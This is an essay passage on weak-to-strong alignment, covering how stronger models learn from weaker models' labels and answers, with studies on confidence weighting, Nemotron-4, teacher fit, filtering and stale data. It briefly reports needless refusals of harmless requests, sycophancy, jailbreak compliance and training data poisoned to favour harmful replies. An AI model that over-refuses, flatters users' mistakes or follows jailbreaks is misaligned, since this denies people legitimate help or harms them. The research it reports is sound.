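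If the reward model used as the standard shares a bias with the weak labeller, such as favouring direct answers over clarifying questions, the weak labels will look better than they are. The test also used everyday requests, which people can judge quite well. The results therefore support using weak models to save money, but provide little evidence about work that people can't evaluate, which was Burns and colleagues' main concern.

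### Giving confident labels more weight

If a weak model's labels are most reliable when one answer is clearly better, the student should learn most from those pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić built a method on this idea in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They replaced the last layer of a small model with one that gives each answer a single score, and trained it on 30% of the human-labelled pairs. It then labelled the other 70%. If it gives the chosen answer a score of $s_c$ and the rejected one $s_r$, the pair's weight in the student's training is

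$$w = 2\,\sigma(s_c-s_r)-1.$$

A gap of 0.2 between the scores gives a weight of 0.10, while a gap of 2 gives 0.76, so near ties have little effect on the student.

The researchers measured how often a reward model scored the trained student's answer above the answer of the same student after SFT alone. A result of 50% would mean that preference training had achieved nothing. They tested students with 13 and 14 billion parameters and three training methods (DPO and two variants). Across the two human-labelled datasets, HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, the averages were 64.3% with human labels, 63.9% with plain weak labels and 67.8% with confidence weights. The researchers also report gains over "human" labels on UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 produced those labels.

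In those tests, both students trained on the same 70% of the pairs. The weighted method also averaged higher than training on all of the human labels. The averages were 70.6% and 65.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, and 68.8% and 66.4% for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student, although the OPT student did better with human labels on the combined HH-RLHF data. When the weak model trained on only 20% of the labels, the result was 70.3% against 69.7%. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, and scores often varied by several points between different parts of the test set, so the last comparison is effectively a tie.

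The comparison also puts human labels at a disadvantage, because only the weak labels had weights. Clear-cut pairs may be better training data, whoever labels them. Tao and Li's experiments give this some support. Their OPT-1.3B student scored 4.78 when it trained only on pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed, and 4.57 when it trained on an equally large random set. The labels in both sets matched the human ones, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs.

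In some cases, human labels are also a weak baseline. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the 13-billion-parameter OPT student trained with DPO on human labels to the SFT version only 43.9% of the time, so the DPO training had apparently made this student worse. Confidence weighting raised the figure to 51.9%, which is better than with human labels but barely better than SFT.

The method still relies on a reward model. The small labeller trains on human preference pairs with the same loss as the reward model in ordinary RLHF, and it also outputs a score. Afzali and colleagues found that labellers trained this way agreed with people on 64.8% of pairs, versus 54.9% for labellers that used implicit rewards, as Tao and Li's did.

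All of these students trained on a fixed set of answers. In a test closer to RLHF, Afzali and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter student write new pairs during training for the weak model to label. On HH-RLHF, the student then beat its SFT version 55.1% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it trained with a dedicated reward model of about the same size as the judge. On the Reddit summaries, the student with the weak labeller won less than 50% of the time, which Afzali and colleagues attribute to its new answers being unlike those the labeller had trained on. Weak labels can therefore match human ones in DPO on existing pairs, but this does not make them a substitute for all of RLHF.

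### Nemotron-4: a weaker model's data at scale

Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters from the chipmaker NVIDIA, comes closer to the proposal because weaker models wrote most of its training answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) calls the procedure "Iterative Weak-to-Strong Alignment". It ran alongside pretraining, so each round could start from a better base model:

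1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a smaller open model that was already aligned, generated conversations and preference data.
2. NVIDIA used this data to align an unfinished checkpoint of the 340-billion-parameter base model. The resulting assistant surpassed Mixtral.
3. That assistant generated the next round of data, which NVIDIA used to align a later checkpoint.

NVIDIA concluded that a student can surpass its teacher. It credits the improvement to stronger base models and better data, but both changed between rounds, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The first student also had a stronger base model than Mixtral's, which fits the view that alignment draws out ability the student already has.

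Models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. They also generated many of the prompts, starting from about 3,000 topics, some collected by hand. NVIDIA added real requests from public chat logs, which were harder than the synthetic ones. A model produced conversations by alternating between the roles of user and assistant for three turns.

People supplied about 20,000 examples. NVIDIA used half for SFT and the other half, which were preference examples, to train a reward model that rated answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA then used the reward model to remove synthetic conversations that scored below a threshold and, in later rounds, to choose the better answer in most preference pairs. It had first used a language model as the judge, but that model was right on only 54% of a set of hard chat comparisons, compared with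 87% for the reward model.

The reward model also shaped the final stage of training. DPO uses only the order of two answers, so it treats a slightly worse answer in the same way as a terrible one. NVIDIA's alternative, Reward-aware Preference Optimization, trains the student towards

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\;\approx\;\eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

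The left side is the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers, and the right side is the gap in their reward model scores, multiplied by a constant $\eta$. If the reward model gives two answers similar scores, the student learns to give them similar implicit rewards.

Three rounds of this method, using 300,000 pairs, raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a multi-turn conversation test, from 7.90 to 8.22 out of 10. The share of prompts on which it followed every checkable instruction rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. Some of the gain in instruction following may have come from programs that checked answers directly.

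Nemotron-4 is good evidence that a large student can surpass the weaker model that wrote its first training answers. NVIDIA replaced nearly all of the human-written text with synthetic text, but still used 10,000 human preference examples to decide which of it the student should learn from, so Nemotron-4 doesn't test training without any human feedback.

### What other developers have disclosed

In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported using a related approach for the model, its largest when it came out in February 2025. The approach involved new techniques for "training larger and more powerful models with data derived from smaller models". OpenAI credited these techniques with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation. It combined them with SFT and RLHF similar to those used for GPT-4o.

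OpenAI did not say which smaller models it used, how much data they supplied, or whether those models wrote answers, labelled them or did something else. It also gave no results for a version without the new techniques. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. But GPT-4.5 also had much more pretraining, which could explain some or all of that preference.

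GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o had mostly similar safety results. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 99% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 98% for GPT-4o, and both complied with 71% of the acceptable requests in the same set. On a benchmark of known jailbreaks, GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 and GPT-4o scored 0.37. OpenAI's claims about the new techniques are about conversation, not safety.

Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that distillation has largely replaced human-written answers for SFT. Academic studies find that synthetic preference data also perform about as well as human data, but the leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This could mean that academic tests miss something that matters in a product. Developers may also need people most for the hardest tasks, where models are less reliable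 judges.

### Can the strong model do without a weaker teacher?

If a base model has already learned to behave well, developers may be able to draw this out with a few human examples and no teacher model. Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues tried this at Meta in *ALMA* (2024), using the base version of Llama 3 8B. They used 5,000 example answers from a public dataset and 4,000 human ratings. People scored two answers to each of 2,000 prompts from 0 to 10.

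After supervised fine-tuning on the examples, the model generated the rest of the training data. It wrote 100 million prompts, from which the researchers picked a varied 50,000 for each round. It wrote 200 answers to each of these, and a judge trained from the same base model on the 4,000 ratings picked the best. The researchers fine-tuned the base model again on all the selected answers and repeated the process for ten rounds.

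A judge that gives whole-number scores can't do this well, because dozens of the 200 answers may get a 9. Yasunaga and colleagues instead averaged the possible scores according to the probability $P(k)$ that the judge gave to each:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=0}^{10}k\,P(k).$$

An answer with a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of an 8 gets 8.7, so it ranks below one that is certain to get a 9. The change to probability-weighted scores alone raised the judge's accuracy on a standard test from 67% to 85%.

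On a 10-point scale with GPT-4o as the judge, the final model averaged 8.22 over five sets of prompts, compared with 8.25 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had aligned with millions of human annotations. Most of the improvement came from SFT on the first 5,000 examples, which raised the score to 7.94 from the 4.00 that the base model achieved with three examples in its prompt. The ten rounds that followed, with about 100 million sampled answers, added only 0.28. On these tests, a model needs very little data to learn to behave like an assistant, whether the data come from people or from a weak teacher. The researchers concentrated on helpfulness and accuracy and left safety for later work.

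The results also weaken the financial case for removing the remaining human labels. At Lambert's price of \$1 to \$10 per judgement, 4,000 ratings would cost \$4,000 to \$40,000. The full procedure used 512 high-end processors for about five days, which probably cost more than the ratings would.

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used no new human labels. In its method, Self-Alignment Optimization, a model takes on a persona from a public collection and writes a question that such a person might ask. It then writes two answers, picks the better one according to written criteria, and trains on the resulting preference pairs with a variant of DPO. After Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, trained on 60,000 of its own pairs, its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% to 69.2% and its Arena-Hard score from 40.8%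 to 54.3%. Its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

The method depends heavily on how well the model judges answers. When Gemma trained on answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct but chose the better ones itself, its length-corrected score, as measured by a Qwen model, was 67.3%. When Gemma wrote the answers and Llama chose, the score was 58.4%, barely above the 56.5% Gemma started with. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got slightly worse after training on its own choices, perhaps because it was a poor judge. Size alone does not determine whether the method works, since the even smaller Gemma-2-2B-it improved by 8 points.

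Yin and colleagues' method needed no new labels, but it started with models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions, so it could build on whatever human feedback went into that training. Yasunaga and colleagues, who started with a base model, needed 9,000 labelled examples. They also note that outside models used to generate data may themselves depend on large amounts of uncounted human annotation.

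### Where human judgement enters

The table compares these cases with the proposal in its pure form:

| Case | Earlier alignment | Prompts | Written principles | Filters | Reward model or judge | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure proposal | Human feedback behind the teacher | People choose them | None | None | None | People |
| Weak labels from OPT-125M | Human labels train the labeller | Public dialogue and Reddit data | None | Length only | Implicit reward learned from human labels | Reward models and GPT-4 |
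| Confidence weighting | Human labels, usually 30%, train the labeller | Public datasets | None | Length, plus weights from the labeller | Small scorer trained on human labels | Reward models and GPT-4 |
| Nemotron-4 | Mixtral's earlier alignment, plus 10,000 human examples for SFT | Synthetic, with hand-picked topics and real requests | Instructions for the model judge | Reward model, answer keys and programs | 10,000 human preference examples | Benchmarks and trained annotators |
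| GPT-4.5 | Smaller models, not named | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Safety and quality filters, few details | RLHF, details not disclosed | Human testers and automated tests |
| ALMA | None; 5,000 labelled examples for SFT | Synthetic, from 5,000 seed prompts | Definitions of the 0–10 scale | The judge keeps the best of 200 answers | 4,000 human ratings | GPT-4o and a reward model |
| Self-Alignment Optimization | The model's own instruction training | Synthetic, from a public set of personas | Judging criteria | None | The model itself | GPT-4 and other models |

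One reading of the table is that these methods have moved and reused human feedback without removing it. Each row involves some human judgement, even where nobody labelled anything new. So does ALMoST, which ranked answers by model size but also used human-written example conversations.

Even so, the method saves a lot of human labelling. If OPT-125M learns from a sixteenth of 100,000 pairs, about 6,000 human judgements are enough to produce labels for the other 94,000. NVIDIA's reward model learned from 10,000 preference examples and then ranked hundreds of thousands of pairs. A developer with an aligned model can reuse it to train each new model with almost no extra human labour. For ordinary conversation, most of the human labels in a full RLHF programme may well be unnecessary.

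Reusing human labels also spreads their errors and gaps. When Afzali and colleagues trained the weak labeller on four times as many helpfulness pairs as harmlessness pairs, the student's harmlessness score was 4.4 points lower than with an even mix. They also added pairs deliberately mislabelled to favour harmful replies. As the share of these pairs rose from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. With fewer human labels, each one influences more of the training data, so developers have more reason to check them carefully.

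In the academic studies, people are least involved in the final evaluation. "Matches human feedback" there means that a reward model or a GPT model rated two sets of answers about equally. NVIDIA and OpenAI did have people evaluate their models, but neither compared the result with the same base model trained on human feedback alone. The missing experiment is to train one base model only on a weak teacher's answers and a copy with full RLHF, then have people compare the two without knowing which is which. If a model judge shares the teacher's errors, developers who replace people in the evaluation as well would have no independent way to notice those errors.

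## Which conditions decide whether it works?

Yuan and colleagues raised a student's average score on five reasoning benchmarks by 15 points by fine-tuning it on a weak teacher's answers. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, the same kind of training cut a student's alignment score by a third. Even when the student is well pretrained and training stops in time, the result depends on the teacher's reliability, its fit with the student, the range of prompts, the filter and the age of the answers. Researchers know more about these conditions for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, than for open-ended requests, where the score usually comes from a judge model.

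### The teacher's reliability

A teacher's test score is a poor guide to how useful its solutions are. Yuan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on solutions from two teachers: a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had taught to work through problems step by step, and a 32-billion-parameter base model without that training. On 40 competition problems, the small teacher solved 27.5% and the large one 42.5%. The student solved 40% before training on either teacher's solutions, 52.5% after training on the small teacher's, and still 40% after training on the large one's. On a larger test, the student's score rose from 60.2% to 71.2% with the small teacher and to 67.2% with the large one.

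Using larger base models as teachers brought no meaningful improvement. Among teachers that had learned to reason, size helped up to a point. For a 32-billion-parameter student, replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with a 7-billion-parameter one improved the score by 11.4%, but moving up to a 32-billion-parameter teacher added only 0.4%. In alignment, the equivalent of a teacher that reasons well is presumably one that already behaves as an assistant should, whatever its benchmark scores.

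The closest test on alignment data used labels, not written answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small GPT-2 and Pythia models label about 4,000 pairs of replies for harmlessness, then trained larger models from the same series on those labels. Larger teachers produced more accurate students. The researchers also proved a limit on how far a student's error can differ from its teacher's:

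$$e_{\text{teacher}}-C\sqrt{m}\;\le\;e_{\text{student}}\;\le\;e_{\text{teacher}}+C\sqrt{m}.$$

Here $e$ is a model's average divergence from the correct labels, $m$ is the divergence between teacher and student after training, and $C$ is a constant. As in the misfit theorem, a student can do much better than its teacher only if their outputs still diverge after training.

A similar limit has been proved for *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated teacher is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher becomes overconfident too. In the experiments, the student's calibration error fell and then rose as teachers got larger, so the teacher that produces the most accurate student may not produce the best-calibrated one. Developers who select or weight labels by confidence would need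 to check both accuracy and calibration.

### The fit between teacher and student

Two teachers with the same score can be wrong about different things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of two models overlap. Their full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. For questions with two options and definite answers, it reduces to

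$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a teacher is right 70% of the time and a student 80%. By chance they would both be right on 56% of questions and both wrong on 6%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.62. If the observed share is 0.81, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between independent mistakes and the greatest possible overlap.

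Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more from a weak teacher's labels on tasks where $\kappa$ was lower. Goel and colleagues think this is because a teacher has more to add when it knows things the student doesn't. They also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A developer that takes both teacher and student from its own line of models may therefore gain less than one that takes the teacher from a different line.

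With written answers, however, some similarity between teacher and student seems to help. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, collected answers from 20 models to 100,000 open-ended instructions, then fine-tuned five base models of about 1.5 to 4 billion parameters separately on each teacher's answers. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version for almost every student, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was better than the 405-billion-parameter version. Students also tended to do better with teachers from their own family. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model improved most when trained on answers from its own instruction-tuned version, which is the same size.

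Some of these differences may come from how the judge model scores answers rather than from how well the student learned. On a second set of instructions, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 14.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard after training on the smaller Gemma's answers, but only 5.7 after training on GPT-4's. The researchers suspect that the GPT-4 result was lower because GPT-4's answers were shorter and judge models tend to score longer answers higher. The best teacher for this student was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, at 16.2, so size was not a disadvantage in every model family.

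Xu and colleagues propose choosing a teacher by a score that combines quality and fit:

$$\text{score}=\frac{r}{1+\beta L}.$$

The average reward $r$ comes from a reward model, and $L$ is the base model's average loss on the teacher's answers before training. A high loss means the base model gives those answers low probability. With $\beta = 3$, ranking teachers by this score gave an average correlation of 0.89 with their actual ranking. The same reward model without the correction for fit reached 0.87, so most of the predictive power came from the quality of the answers. The other two reward models did worse, at 0.80 and 0.57.

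Mathematics allows a cleaner test because researchers can hold correctness fixed. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, kept only questions that all nine of their teachers had answered correctly, and trained Qwen students of three sizes on each teacher's solutions. More accurate teachers did not consistently produce more accurate students. Their explanation is that two correct solutions can require very different changes from the same student. They estimate the size of that change with

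$$S=(1-\lambda)\,d_A^2\,\|\mu_A\|^2+\lambda\,d_A d_Q\,\mu_A^{\top}\mu_Q.$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ measure how unlikely the answer and the question are under the student model, averaged over their tokens. The vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are averages of the student's internal states over the same tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Computing this estimate takes one pass of each candidate answer through the student, with no training. In each round, the method picks at random among the answers with the lowest estimates, trains the student on them and then scores the candidates again.

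With candidate solutions from 30 teachers, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter student's score on a school mathematics test to 89.4%, compared with 86.9% for the best rival method. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 68.6 against the rival's 62.7. For this open-ended part, all ten candidate answers to each prompt came from one 70-billion-parameter model, so the method was choosing between answers, not teachers. These students had also already been trained to follow instructions. A base model has to change much more to become an assistant, and the answers to which it assigns low probability may include the polite refusals that are most important to teach it.

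The same concern applies to the reweighting methods in Song's survey. They multiply an example's weight by a ratio such as $\pi/\pi_{\text{teacher}}$, so that the student learns less from answers it would rarely write itself. Training on the student's own answers would avoid the mismatch, but it takes more computation and can be unstable when those answers are poor.

Two other studies chose a teacher before training the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) scored how well 200 solutions from each of six candidates suited the student. The chosen teachers were nearly as good as the best ones found by training on every candidate's solutions. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) chose teachers based on the updates their solutions would cause in the student. Students of the chosen teachers did 7% and 2% better on two mathematics tests than students of the teacher that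 itself performed best.

Whether a stronger teacher is better can depend on the stage of training. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models that learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3 during pretraining. During post-training, the stage the proposal concerns, they benefited from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1. In most of these comparisons, even the weaker teacher was at least as capable as the student. They are good evidence that the strongest teacher is not always the best, but they don't show how much weaker than the student a useful teacher can be.

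### The range of prompts

A weak teacher can produce useful training data only for prompts it handles well at least some of the time. In mathematics, Bansal and colleagues varied this directly. They built three datasets of correct solutions from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

- One attempt per problem, which solved 27% of the problems.
- Thirty attempts per problem, which solved 43%, with one correct solution kept for each.
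- The same thirty attempts, with every correct solution kept, about 11 different ones per problem.

All three of their students, including one three times the size of the teacher, did better with the second dataset than with the first, and best with the third. Training on solutions to more problems helped, and so did including several ways to reach the same answer. For open-ended requests, a developer can't count solved problems and has to judge which situations the teacher's good answers cover.

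Data that covers one set of preferences well can also fail to prepare the student for another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, though with reward models rather than students trained on a teacher's answers. A weak reward model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters labelled pairs of replies from one dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter student learned from the labels. They then tested the student, without further training, on other datasets with the same broad aim, helpfulness or harmlessness. These datasets differ in their prompts, the style of the replies and what the labellers preferred. For instance, if the labellers of one dataset favoured long replies, a student could score well on it by rewarding length, but lose that advantage on a dataset whose labellers preferred short ones.

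The table gives the student's accuracy minus the weak teacher's, in percentage points, for four of the 24 combinations of student, training data and new data:

| Student | Training data → new data | Plain training: familiar / new | With anchoring: familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 1.7 / 1.5 | 3.6 / 8.2 |
| Llama | UltraFeedback → Anthropic Helpful | 1.7 / 0.6 | 2.3 / 4.4 |
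| Llama | Anthropic Harmless → RAIL | 3.1 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 0.3 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | −3.1 / 0.0 | 0.3 / −2.6 |

In the third row, the student given plain training clearly outperformed its teacher on familiar data but had no advantage on new data. Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces general features from pretraining with ones specific to the training data, though they say there may be other causes.

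*Anchoring*, their remedy, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before fine-tuning and penalises the student for moving away from it. For a reply of $T$ tokens, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+\frac{\lambda}{d\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t-h_t^{\text{frozen}}\big\|^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the student's internal state at token $t$, made up of $d$ numbers. In training, the penalty covers both replies in a pair. It worked best at the weakest strength they tried, $\lambda = 0.0001$, and lengthened training by about 14% in one representative run.

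Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. It barely helped the Llama student on RAIL, and it made the Qwen student worse on Anthropic Helpful. Simpler steps also gave part of the benefit. For example, stopping training earlier raised the values in the first row of the table to 2.5 and 3.8.

Weak labels caused only a small part of the students' shortfall on new datasets. With plain training, students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the strong model's ceiling, and weak labels accounted for 1.2 of those points. Anchoring cut that part to 0.2. The other 5.2 points remained even when the student trained on correct labels, so a better teacher would not have removed them, but more varied training data might.

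### Filtering

How much a developer needs a filter depends on how often the teacher is wrong. When Bansal and colleagues stopped using an answer key to filter solutions, the cheaper teacher lost its advantage in the Gemma pair but kept it in the Gemini pair. Most of the Gemma solutions were wrong, and students did slightly better with solutions from the 27-billion-parameter model than with three times as many from the 9-billion-parameter one, both with no filter and with a model judge. In the Gemini pair, 40% to 48% of solutions were wrong, and the cheaper model, Flash, remained the better source with or without the judge.

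More samples can even do harm if the wrong ones aren't filtered out. Without a filter, two of the three students learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the larger number of wrong solutions in the bigger set. Faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer was less of a problem. It was 7 percentage points more common in the smaller Gemma's solutions than in the larger one's, but students trained on the smaller model's solutions reasoned no worse.

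For open-ended instructions, Xu and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and ranked them with a reward model. The 4-billion-parameter student averaged 13.9 when it trained on the best answer to each prompt, 13.8 on a random one and 12.0 on the worst, so avoiding bad answers mattered more than finding the best. The teacher was larger than the student and already a good assistant. A weaker teacher would probably produce more bad answers for the reward model to filter out.

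A model judge can also miss the teacher's mistakes because it tends to make the same ones. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers to difficult questions without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was right on 41% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions. It accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which was right on 51%. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from the teacher's own model family to filter out the teacher's mistakes is therefore risky.

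### The age of the data

Developers often reuse a set of good answers to train later models. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways such data go stale. *Specification staleness* occurs when the developer changes its guidelines. For example, if the new guidelines allow answers to medical questions, old refusals still train new models to refuse them. *Capability staleness* occurs when an older, less capable model wrote the answers, and training on them can reduce the new model's capabilities towards those of the older one.

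As an alternative, the researchers trained the student on its own fresh answers. The student first answered a plain question. The researchers then added something that should make no difference, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a role-play meant to get round a refusal, and fine-tuned the student to respond as it had to the plain version. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on acceptable answers from older models. In the experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, the older answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the jailbreak experiments, they came from the student's previous generation, so Gemma 2 supplied answers for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

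These are the models' scores afterwards on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Student | Sycophancy: GPT-3.5's answers | Sycophancy: own fresh answers | Jailbreaks: previous generation's answers | Jailbreaks: own fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.7 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.4 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 85.4 |

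Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.3 before the sycophancy training and 24 points lower after training on GPT-3.5's answers. Those answers also made it slightly more sycophantic, while its own answers made it less so. In the jailbreak experiments, all three models again scored lower when trained on older answers, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and each score had a margin of error of about a point.

Neither source of answers was clearly better against jailbreaks. After training on the previous generation's answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 11.2% of attacks in one set, compared with 2.9% after training on its own answers. But it also answered 87.5% of a set of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 73.1%. The pattern was reversed for the smallest Gemma, which resisted more attacks but refused more harmless requests after training on the older answers.

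Irpan and colleagues call the evidence on capability staleness mixed. They suggest the results differ because GPT-3.5 was much further behind its students than the previous generation of Gemma and Gemini models was. They also leave open whether the damage comes from lower ability or just a different style. They did not test specification staleness, but argue that fresh answers follow whatever policy the current model has learned, so nobody has to rewrite them when the policy changes.

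Developers could not replace a weak teacher's answers with fresh answers from the student, because that method assumes a student that already behaves well on plain prompts, and a base model does not. They could train the student on the teacher's answers first and on its own later. The students in these experiments were also finished assistants, so old data could harm them more than it would harm a base model.

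### What a developer could check

The table lists each condition and the kind of task the evidence comes from. The checks are suggestions based on the experiments, and these studies tested only one of them, scoring sample answers, as a way of choosing data.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence | Tested on | Check before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable teacher | Sound reasoning or conduct, more than a high test score | Yuan and colleagues: a small reasoning model taught better than a base model 21 times its size | Mathematics | Have people grade a sample of answers for each kind of request |
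| Different mistakes | A teacher that is right on some questions the student gets wrong | Goel and colleagues: larger gains where mistakes overlapped less | Labels on 15 tasks | Measure the overlap on questions with known answers |
| Answers that suit the student | Good answers that the student can learn from easily | Xu and colleagues; Hu and colleagues: the strongest teacher was often not the best | Open-ended instructions; mathematics | Score about 200 answers from each candidate teacher with the untrained student |
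| Wide range of prompts | Good answers across the situations users will bring | Bansal and colleagues: more solved problems helped; Le and colleagues: some gains vanished on new preferences | Mathematics; reward models | Compare the prompts with real requests, and set aside test data from another source |
| Effective filter | Removal of bad answers without losing many good ones | Bansal and colleagues: a weaker teacher's advantage could depend on an answer key; Xu and colleagues: the worst answers did the most harm | Mathematics; open-ended instructions | Try the filter on answers of known quality, with a judge from another model family |
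| Current policy | Answers that follow today's guidelines | Irpan and colleagues: an argument, without a direct test | None | Review a sample against the guidelines and regenerate answers that conflict |
| Recent enough teacher | Answers that do not drag down the student's abilities | Irpan and colleagues: a large loss with GPT-3.5's answers, small or uncertain ones with the previous generation's | Sycophancy and jailbreaks | Run a small pilot and compare knowledge scores before and after |

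## What flaws does the stronger model inherit?

The stronger model can average out mistakes that the weaker model makes at random. If the weaker model makes the same mistake every time, nothing in its answers distinguishes the mistake from a correct answer, so the stronger model learns it too. Some traits even pass to the stronger model through training data that show no visible sign of them.

### Random and systematic errors

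Suppose two teachers each answer 1,000 harmless prompts, 100 of which mention bleach. Each needlessly refuses 100 prompts, but one does so at random, while the other treats the word "bleach" as a sign of danger. A student learns how often each kind of prompt gets a refusal, then always gives its most probable answer. With invented numbers:

| Teacher's errors | Bleach prompts it refuses | Other prompts it refuses | Prompts its student refuses |
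|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | None |
| Systematic | 91 of 100 | 9 of 900 | All 100 about bleach |

As in the theory of pretraining by Yao and colleagues, random errors cancel out over many examples but a teacher's bias remains. More answers would therefore not help the biased teacher's student, even though both teachers have the same error rate. The cancelling also depends on how the student picks its answers. If it sampled them at random, it would refuse about a tenth of the prompts with either teacher.

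Using several teachers can turn a systematic error into a minority one. Suppose developers take equal shares of answers from three teachers, one with the bleach problem and two that refuse only 1% of bleach prompts. Refusals then make up 31% of the combined answers to those prompts, and the student's most probable response is to answer. If two of the three teachers have the problem, the figure is 61% and the student refuses every time. Goel and colleagues found that leading models make increasingly similar mistakes, so using three teachers may offer less protection than if their mistakes were unrelated.

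For a teacher that scores answers, statistics offers a way to separate the sources of error. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, split the average squared error into four terms. If $r^*$ is an answer's true score, $\hat r$ the teacher's estimate, and a bar marks an average over answers to one prompt, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r^*-\hat r)^2\big]=(\bar{\hat r}-\bar r^*)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)+\mathrm{Var}(r^*)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r^*,\hat r).$$

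A teacher that scores every answer exactly 0.2 too high has an error of 0.04, all of it from the first term, the squared bias. The other three terms cancel because the teacher's estimates rise and fall exactly with the true scores.

Osooli and colleagues also looked for errors that the student did not copy from the teacher. They counted cases where the student was confidently wrong about which of two replies people preferred, while the teacher was nearly undecided. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the student's confidence in the preferred reply would be below 40% and the teacher's between 40% and 60%. They call this "blind-spot deception", although it measures confident error, not intent to deceive.

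They tested four combinations of SFT and reinforcement learning on two preference datasets. Of the quantities they analyzed, the variance of the student's scores was most strongly associated with these errors. This is partly expected, because a model can be confidently wrong only if some of its scores are far from 50%. Still, the result means developers cannot find all of a student's faults by listing its teacher's.

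### The goblins in OpenAI's models

A systematic error can be as small as overusing a word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

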